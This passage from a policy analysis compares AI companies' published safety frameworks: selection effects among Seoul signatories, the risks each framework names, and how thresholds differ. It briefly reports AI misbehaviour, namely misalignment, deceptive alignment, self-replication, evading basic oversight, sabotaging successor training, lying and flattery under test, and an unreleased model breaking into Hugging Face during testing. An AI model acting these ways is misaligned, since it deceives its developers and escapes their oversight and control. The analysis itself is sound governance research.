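### Selection and expected regulation

These comparisons are subject to selection bias. A company already drafting a framework gives up little by promising to publish one, so it is more likely to sign than a company with no such plans. The two would behave differently afterwards even without a pledge. The gap between signatories and non-signatories therefore includes both the effect of signing and the difference that existed beforehand.

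Some of that earlier difference is visible among the signatories. Six of the seven that published policies for Bletchley later had a framework, compared with six of the other thirteen. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is an even better predictor. All six members that Wang's team lists (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Without the three members that published before Seoul, the comparison is three of three members with six of the fourteen other signatories.

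Signing is therefore most likely to have made a difference at companies that had neither taken part before Bletchley nor joined the Forum, and that published only after signing or at about the same time. Cohere, G42, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI fit this description. Any of them might have written a framework anyway, but their earlier behaviour gives less reason to think so. G42 had help from SaferAI, which it might not have sought if it hadn't had to produce a framework.

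Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, in which companies with poor practices join a voluntary programme because they have the most to gain from its reputation, and free riding, in which companies enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others. A company that signed three days before the deadline and published nothing could fit either description, though it might also have intended to comply and then lost interest or staff. If enough such companies signed, a simple comparison would make the pledge look less effective than it was.

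The main rival explanation is that companies expected regulation. The European Union and some American states were moving towards rules on safety frameworks, and a company might publish early to influence those rules or to prepare for them. All twelve companies had already published when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025 and California's governor signed that state's law in September, so they could have been anticipating the rules but were not yet obeying them.

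Regulation better explains what happened next. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral, however, signed the European code, which asks developers to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, but had still not released one to the public by June 2026.

### Evidence from two other voluntary programmes

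The White House study looks more broadly at how AI companies treat voluntary promises. Wang's team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own wording. The indicators included whether a company had tested its models with outside experts and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. The team scored sixteen companies on every indicator, accepting only evidence that the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

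The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero meant that the team found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have had strong security without disclosing it. Publishing a framework is easier to verify, because the public document is what the company promised.

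The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The pattern among the Seoul signatories is similar, and the cause is unclear in both cases. Keener companies may have signed first, but the earliest signatories also had about seventeen months to act before the cut-off, while Apple had five. Wang and colleagues did not score companies outside the agreement, so the 53% does not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

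A well-known study of a chemical industry programme did include companies that hadn't joined. The American industry's trade association started the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members accepted codes of conduct on the environment, health and safety, but at first there were no explicit penalties for ignoring them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two opposing predictions about the programme. Supporters of such programmes expected shared norms and pressure from other members to improve companies' behaviour, while critics expected companies to benefit from the reputation without making the effort.

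King and Lenox compared the pollution records of members and non-members and found no sign that members were improving faster. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even powerful pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

That result depended on including non-members. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox thought the chemical industry as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might have credited Responsible Care. The Seoul pledge could be wrongly credited in the same way if concern about AI was pushing all the leading developers towards frameworks in 2024, whether or not they had signed.

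The Responsible Care result is better evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks than about whether they publish them. Pollution is an outcome, and cutting it can mean rebuilding a plant. The Seoul signatories had to produce a document, which is easier, and it was obvious within a day whether they had done so. A pledge could get companies to publish frameworks and still fail in the way that Responsible Care did, if the companies then carried on as before.

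Responsible Care later became stricter. In its reply to the research in 2002, the industry pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argued that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The companies at Seoul agreed to no such checks, so METR, the Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute began checking compliance themselves. These groups can embarrass a company but cannot fine it or demand to see its records. Sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework.

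## Which risks do the published frameworks name?

Eleven of the twelve published frameworks name biological or chemical weapons, ten name cyberattacks, and six name automated AI research, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. Of the nine companies that published frameworks after Seoul, only three name automated AI research.

### How the table sorts the risks

Companies describe similar dangers in different words, so any count depends on how we group them. The table uses these rules:

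- Weapons: the company names biological or chemical weapons. The cell shows which kinds of weapon it covers.
- Cyberattacks: the company names attacks on computer systems as a risk. Malware alone does not count.
- Automated AI research: the company treats AI that does AI research as a source of danger, either separately or within a wider category.
- Loss of control: the company names loss of control, self-replication, a high degree of autonomy, or misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.
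- Manipulation: the company names persuasion or manipulation.
- Discrimination: the company names illegal discrimination.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN | Yes, under study | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Under study, not counted | – | – |
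| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes (misalignment) | Yes | – |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes (self-replication) | – | – |
| Naver | Biochemical | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware only | – | – | – | Yes |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes (within autonomy) | Yes (autonomy) | – | – |
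| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

METR's list is inconsistent about the two cells marked "under study". Anthropic had said that cyber operations needed investigation, but had not decided what level of capability would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had put self-replication and several related capabilities in a similar category. METR's list includes cyber operations for Anthropic but omits the OpenAI capabilities, and the table follows METR.

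### Counting the twelve

Cohere is the only company that names neither biological nor chemical weapons. Its list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The other eleven cover biological weapons in some form, but only six also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

OpenAI was in that group until its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the December 2023 version, moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the main categories. OpenAI argued that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about such weapons. OpenAI also planned to use its biological tests as indicators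 for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considered biological threats potentially more severe.

If OpenAI is right that testing is difficult, a company that lists "CBRN" risks may not be able to measure all four. xAI lists all four, for example, but the internal benchmark METR quotes contains only biology and chemistry questions. Six frameworks name all four risks, but fewer companies may have tests for nuclear or radiological weapons.

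Ten of the twelve companies name cyberattacks. The exceptions are Naver, which gives biochemical weapons as its example of misuse, and Cohere, which has a malware category. Counting that category would raise the total to eleven. Leaving out Anthropic, which had not settled on a threshold, would lower it to nine, or three quarters of the companies.

Six companies name automated AI research as a risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft is a borderline case, because it mentions AI research only at the highest level of a category called "advanced autonomy". Meta is also borderline but is not among the six. In its 2025 framework, Meta told evaluators to consider automated AI research when estimating what a model could do, but did not treat it as a danger in itself. The total could therefore be between five and seven.

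Half of the twelve companies' published frameworks name all three of biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomous AI development. Those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among them. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 online comparison, found that these three companies tracked "basically the same three" areas.

### The nine frameworks that followed Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name all three risks. Of the other nine companies, eight name biological or chemical weapons, seven name cyberattacks, and three (Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) name automated AI research.

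Every company that names automated AI research also names biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver, Meta, G42, xAI and NVIDIA name biological weapons but not automated AI research. If each of these five had picked one of those two risks at random, there would have been only about a 6% chance of all five picking the same one.

This suggests that misuse risks, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, spread to more frameworks than risks from what AI systems do themselves or from how fast they improve. One possible reason is that companies name the risks most relevant to their own work. Magic was trying to automate research and coding, so it had an obvious reason to worry about automated AI research, while a company whose models are far from doing research has less to say about it. That explanation fits Naver or G42 better than Meta or xAI, which left out automated AI research even though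 they were spending heavily to catch up with the leading developers.

### Grouping automated AI research with loss of control

The size of the gap depends on how automated AI research is classified, and companies disagree about that. In September 2025 Google DeepMind described the risk as the misuse of models that could speed up AI progress. By April 2026 it covered the risk in the same section as misalignment. In the passage that METR quotes, Amazon worried that automated research could hasten the development of models that pose greater weapons and cyber risks. OpenAI worried that new capabilities would appear faster than its oversight could handle, and that people might lose control of the system itself.

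A reader could reasonably count automated AI research and loss of control as one category. Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Microsoft and xAI name loss of control or something close to it. Eight of the twelve companies name at least one of the two risks, including five of the nine that published after Seoul. The combined category is only slightly less common than biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only Meta, G42 and NVIDIA name biological weapons without naming either of the two risks, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

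Which risk comes third also depends on how the risks are grouped. METR ranks automated AI research among the three most common threats and treats self-replication, misalignment and loss of control as separate, less common ones. Combined, those three appear in four of the nine later frameworks, while automated AI research appears in three. Across all twelve frameworks, automated AI research appears in six and the combined group in five, or six if we count the capabilities OpenAI lists as under study. The place of automated AI research on the common list therefore depends a good deal on the three companies that wrote their frameworks first, all of which name it.

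Companies use similar labels for very different risks, however, which is a good argument against combining them. Magic describes a model that keeps itself running through cybercrime and uses the proceeds to make copies of itself. Microsoft describes a model that can complete several days' worth of human work on its own. xAI's example tests for loss of control measure whether a model lies under pressure and whether it flatters its users. Testing for flattery reveals little about self-replication, so the combined count overstates how much these companies agree.

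### Self-replication loses its place

In May 2024, all three existing frameworks covered autonomy and self-replication. Over the next sixteen months, each company reduced the role of these risks in its framework or changed how it described them.

Anthropic was the first to drop self-replication as a threshold, in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that self-replication became a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had originally wanted some trigger in place while it worked out what the threats were, but it later decided that models with the abilities it had first described would not need the stricter protections. In the same revision, it added the threshold for automated AI research.

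OpenAI followed in April 2025 by splitting up its "model autonomy" category. It saw AI self-improvement as a distinct risk with its own tests, and made it one of three tracked categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. Self-replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) became "research categories" because OpenAI considered those threats too poorly understood to track in the same way.

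Google DeepMind's first framework included a category for autonomy. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second framework, from February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The third, from September 2025, listed misalignment but had no separate entry for autonomy.

Magic is now the only one of the twelve companies with self-replication as a main category. It published its framework in mid-2024, and its four risks match the four in Google DeepMind's first framework. This suggests that a company's list partly reflects what the leading developers were tracking when it wrote its framework. Most of the later signatories published theirs in February 2025, after Anthropic had stopped treating self-replication as a main category.

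### Disagreement over persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. The reason lies partly in a new set of entry requirements. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or could exist, that closely track the potential for that harm.
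- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

OpenAI, one of the three companies that published a framework before Seoul, acknowledged that Meta's first framework, published after Seoul, had partly informed these criteria. Meta's current policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria nearly identical to OpenAI's, but no separate one for measurability.

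OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems it raised needed solutions across society. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but a likely candidate is the last, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Journalists, platforms and opponents have time to respond to a campaign to change voters' minds, whereas the harm from a released pathogen cannot be undone. Meta acknowledged that its own criteria also exclude harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, but wrote that these harms remain serious and that it deals with them elsewhere.

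These criteria therefore favour weapons and cyberattacks over slower social harms. That may be sensible for a document about emergencies, since a company can watch for a slow harm and change course. But a slow harm can also be very large, and millions of people may have used the model before the company has clear evidence of the harm.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, defined this as the risk that people could misuse models to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said it had developed new tests, some with human participants.

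Google DeepMind and OpenAI largely agreed on how manipulation works. Google DeepMind also noted that the harm would develop more slowly than others and that society could defend itself. It used those points to argue against costly security measures for models with this capability, while OpenAI treated the need for a response across society as a reason to deal with persuasion outside its framework. They disagreed mainly about whether a framework for severe risks should include a slow harm that is hard to measure. Google DeepMind had not fully resolved the measurement problem either, since it still labelled its manipulation threshold "exploratory" in April 2026.

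NVIDIA is the only later signatory that names manipulation, and only NVIDIA and Cohere name discrimination. METR notes that both companies focus on risks in particular fields of use as well as, or instead of, catastrophes. The White House and the British government both asked developers to test for bias in 2023, but ten of the twelve frameworks still do not list discrimination, so government attention was evidently not enough to put a risk on the shared list. Listing self-replication had even broader official support, including from the ministers at Seoul, yet it became less common in the frameworks.

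### Changes in 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published revised frameworks in 2026. The next table compares the risks in METR's December list with those in the newer versions.

| Company | December 2025 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, automated research, misaligned AI |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The same risks, with automated AI research and misalignment in one section |
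| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

Anthropic's list changed the most. Its policy of July 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons. It adds one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training and testing of its successors. Anthropic also widened its automated AI research category to include fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, although for now it tests only for AI research.

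Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company covers cyber risk in a separate document. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names cyber risk as one of four main concerns and notes that AI models can now find critical software vulnerabilities at large scale. A count of the risks Anthropic names would therefore leave out cyber risk if it used only the main policy.

Google DeepMind kept its categories but added a lower tier of warning levels for less extreme harm. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out where it is running and get around basic oversight. The company uses this level to decide when to start regular assessments of misalignment risk.

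Meta added loss of control and chose two failures that it could measure: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. It did not try to list the disasters that loss of control might cause, because it thought many of them were impossible to foresee.

Automated AI research appears under the first failure. Meta describes a scenario, made possible by autonomous AI research, in which AI development accelerates until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Under the rules for the first table, this counts as naming automated AI research, which Meta's 2025 framework did not do.

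Meta had to treat loss of control differently to include it in its framework. Its criteria require a causal path to a catastrophe, but for this risk it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stopped working as intended. It made no similar assumption for manipulation. A company can therefore use its judgement in applying the criteria and adapt them for a risk it has come to take seriously.

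The following table shows how the counts change with these revisions. For the other nine companies it uses the versions in METR's comparison.

| Risk named | All twelve, December 2025 | All twelve, with 2026 revisions | Nine after Seoul, December 2025 | Nine after Seoul, with 2026 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Full CBRN | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
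| Automated AI research | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss of control, autonomy or misalignment | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Either of the previous two | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across all twelve companies, the combined category of automated AI research and loss of control is now named as often as cyberattacks. Among the nine later publishers, it is named by one fewer company than cyberattacks and two fewer than biological and chemical weapons. Meta accounts for all of the change in that group. The misuse categories' early lead has narrowed, but mostly because a few very large developers revised their frameworks.

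The counts would change again if they included the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws. Anthropic's document covers cyberattacks, all four CBRN risks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, according to the company's announcement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With both included, ten companies would name cyberattacks; seven, the full CBRN group; eight, loss of control; and three, manipulation.

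OpenAI now has two lists that differ on the most disputed categories. The *Preparedness Framework* lists self-improvement as its own category and omits persuasion. The legal document includes self-improvement under loss of control and lists manipulation as a separate category. OpenAI sets levels of risk for the other three categories but not for manipulation, where it still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

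## Do companies that name the same risk set the same threshold?

Companies that name the same risk usually set different thresholds. Most large US developers would add safeguards once a model could help people with limited training make a known biological weapon. They differ on how to measure that help, how much harm the weapon must be able to do, and what the company must do next. The same test result could therefore require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards while another company released a similar model as planned.

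Of the nine frameworks in which METR found capability thresholds, eight belong to US companies.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

The table uses Anthropic's wording from July 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September. For the other companies, the table uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025, though Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since.

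| Company and level | Whose ability rises | Compared with | Towards what harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Making and deploying weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls and protection against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | A weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | The same protections across more uses |
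| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Not stated | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production of a regulated or novel one | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
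| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Microsoft, High | People with a science education (known weapons) or a doctorate (novel ones) | Not stated, but public information counts as Low | Developing and delivering a CBRN weapon | The level guides decisions on safeguards and release |
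| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill, up to groups with extensive resources | What people could do without the model | Known medium-impact weapons, up to novel high-impact ones | A halt if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |

Amazon's category covers models that could guide malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons. Once a model crosses what Amazon calls a critical capability threshold, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards".

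The companies agree most about whose ability matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all cover both people with some scientific education who want to make a known weapon and more expert people who want to make a new one. Magic makes a similar distinction between a non-expert who could produce a viable pandemic agent and an expert who could produce a novel threat. But OpenAI calls a science graduate a "novice", while Microsoft calls the same person "medium-skilled" and reserves part of its highest level, Critical, for people with less skill. A model that could guide someone with no scientific training to make a known weapon could therefore reach the top level at Microsoft but only the lower one at OpenAI.

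The baselines differ more, and they matter because public AI models keep improving. If each new model helps a would-be attacker slightly more than the one before, no release adds much compared with the previous model, even if the total help after ten releases is large. OpenAI's High threshold compares models with the tools of 2021, so the measured help keeps growing. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, has the same effect. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's equally helpful model could count in favour of release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

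Companies also mean different things by severe harm. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 3,000 people would meet OpenAI's bar of thousands of deaths, but it might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's definition. Microsoft's High level applies to any known CBRN threat and has no figure for harm.

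The safeguards range from a general promise to a halt in development. OpenAI allows development to continue with tighter security at its High threshold but calls for a halt at its Critical threshold. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably misuse or steal its models. Anthropic estimates that this would take roughly the fourth security level on a scale developed by RAND, a US research organisation. It has a more modest plan for itself, which is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

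### One test result under four frameworks

Suppose a company asks people with science degrees to write a plan for producing a known biological agent, and experts judge the plans. With the tools of 2021, 10% of participants write a workable plan. With a rival's model that is already public, 35% do, and with the company's new model, 40% do. Neither model makes participants better at planning how to deploy the agent.

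Under OpenAI's framework, this model has probably reached the High threshold, which concerns the ability to *create* a known threat. The relevant comparison is between 10% and 40%. OpenAI would need safeguards against misuse before releasing the model.

Microsoft's High level concerns the ability to *develop and deliver* a weapon. Under a strict reading, a model that helps with development but not delivery falls short of this level. A more cautious reader could reply that help with development makes the whole task easier.

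Meta has the best case for releasing the model without further safeguards. The new model adds only five percentage points to what the rival's model already offers, so it hardly enables anything "uniquely". Two of Meta's scenarios also require small groups to succeed at complex laboratory work, and a written plan cannot show that they would.

The result would change little at Anthropic. Its threshold includes deployment, so on a strict reading the model would not cross it, but Anthropic has already promised to maintain the protections that crossing it would require.

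In practice, companies would run several tests and use their judgement. Even at OpenAI, someone could argue that a rise from 10% to 40% on a written exercise is not "meaningful" assistance, since the framework does not define the word numerically. The example shows only that these four companies could reach different decisions while each followed its own framework.

### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judges that the two describe roughly the same harm. However, OpenAI's threshold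 depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on the damage that would result. A model that could break into ordinary company networks by itself, but mostly in ways that led to small losses, could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. Google DeepMind has no equivalent level, and neither does Anthropic, whose main policy has no cyber threshold.

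This difference now affects a real model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The April 2025 framework calls for a halt at that point until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra by 18 August, when it thought the model might be at that level. It had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For its most capable models, it had required new monitoring during this kind of training, and the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing required.

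A threshold can therefore have real drawbacks for a company. But it may not have been the only reason for the pause, because one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even a well-worded threshold will not trigger in time if a company misjudges a model's abilities.

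If Anthropic had built a model with Astra's abilities, the model would not have crossed any cyber threshold in Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic might still have added safeguards, since it treats cyber risk as a serious concern elsewhere, but it would not have had to explain that decision by reference to a threshold it had published in advance.

### Automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both define thresholds for automated AI research partly by its effect on their own work. OpenAI sets its High threshold at help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its Critical threshold requires either an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed continuing for several months.

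Anthropic has a single threshold, which it can also cross in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. This speedup must plausibly be due in large part to automation, and must make further acceleration likely.

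Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the improvement made in a year. In Anthropic's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year on a scale that combines computing power and better methods. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), and five years in one, the speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold, would be about 59,000-fold.

If automation tripled the speed of progress and further acceleration looked likely, Anthropic's threshold would apply, along with its plans to log all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous aims and have outsiders review its risk report. The speedup would still be too small to meet OpenAI's measure for Critical. OpenAI would probably have reached its High threshold earlier, but the only safeguard required at that level is tighter security.

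A model could also reach OpenAI's High threshold before Anthropic's. If research became harder just as AI made researchers twice as productive, progress might continue at its old speed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this would not cross its threshold, because the trend would give no strong reason to expect acceleration. OpenAI's threshold could well apply, since it depends on how much the model helps researchers, not on overall progress.

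Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and to test. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, clarified in April what it meant by doubling the speed of progress, and revised the threshold again in July. In February, it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like.

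### How precise are the thresholds?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also noted a lack of quantitative risk thresholds, which are limits on the acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. METR found that xAI and Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks than most other companies. A benchmark score is easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", but it is not a probability of harm. To get that probability, someone has to estimate how much more likely an attack becomes when a model's score rises from, say, 60% to 80%.

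Stelling and colleagues examined this problem in their December 2025 study of the twelve frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, and for each score they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They wanted each company to begin with a risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm the company would accept. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For instance, it might promise that if a model scored above 70% on a certain test, its filters would stop 99.9% of dangerous requests. It would also have to show why that combination kept the remaining risk within its tolerance. None of the biological thresholds in the table above includes a number for either the sign of danger or the safeguards.

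The median framework scored 18% overall. Stelling's team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

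Thresholds belong mainly to the second row, which has the lowest score achievable by combining the best parts of existing frameworks. A company with weak governance could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but no combination of existing frameworks would give it a good set of thresholds. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. They scored whether frameworks contained commitments, not how good those commitments were, so a company could earn credit for a precise but badly chosen limit.

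### A proposal for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, tries to translate the wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into measures that outsiders could audit. It proposes a minimum that would apply to every company, and any company could set a stricter threshold of its own. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the common measure is expected harm. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

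expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million a year.

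When an attack has several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With four stages and a 50% chance at each, about 6% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each chance to 70%, 24% succeed. Moderate help at every stage can therefore matter more than a lot of help at one. This is a reason not to judge a model by its best result on a single task.

The last part of the calculation multiplies expected harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for a public online service and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If the factor were 0.25 for vetted access and 1.5 for open weights, the model in the example would add $50 million of expected harm under vetted access and $300 million with open weights. Companies that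 accept the same limit on harm could therefore need different limits on capability.

The method worked best for cyberattacks, although the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations. Even existing harm is hard to measure. They used an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a regulator allowed a model to add 1% to existing harm, the limit would be $5 billion a year using the first figure and $166 million using the second.

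The researchers concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. More frameworks name this risk than any other, and the companies describe it in fairly similar terms, but a shared numerical threshold is further away than for cyberattacks.

For automated AI research, the paper drops expected harm as a measure, because faster progress could worsen many risks without leading to one particular disaster. It proposes measuring AI progress, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. The researchers say the resulting minimum already covers all three companies' wording. The companies may find it easier to agree here than the difference between doubling and quintupling suggests, since each could still choose to act earlier than the minimum requires.

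### Should companies share thresholds?

Companies have a reasonable case for setting their own thresholds. A developer that publishes its weights creates different risks from one that can monitor every user and withdraw access. Tests are also changing quickly. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's decision to rewrite a framework that largely dates from 2023 suggests that a common standard agreed at Seoul might already be out of date.

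A mistake in a shared threshold would affect every company that adopted it. With several approaches in use, outsiders can at least compare them and see which give earlier warnings.

That advantage depends on being able to compare the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that outsiders often cannot, partly because companies rely on private tests, so a company can defend almost any release. This puts pressure on competitors with stricter rules to relax them. Astra is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because OpenAI declared that its own model had crossed its highest cyber threshold. But OpenAI chose the threshold and made the judgement itself, and a competitor with vaguer wording could have avoided saying whether its model had crossed one.

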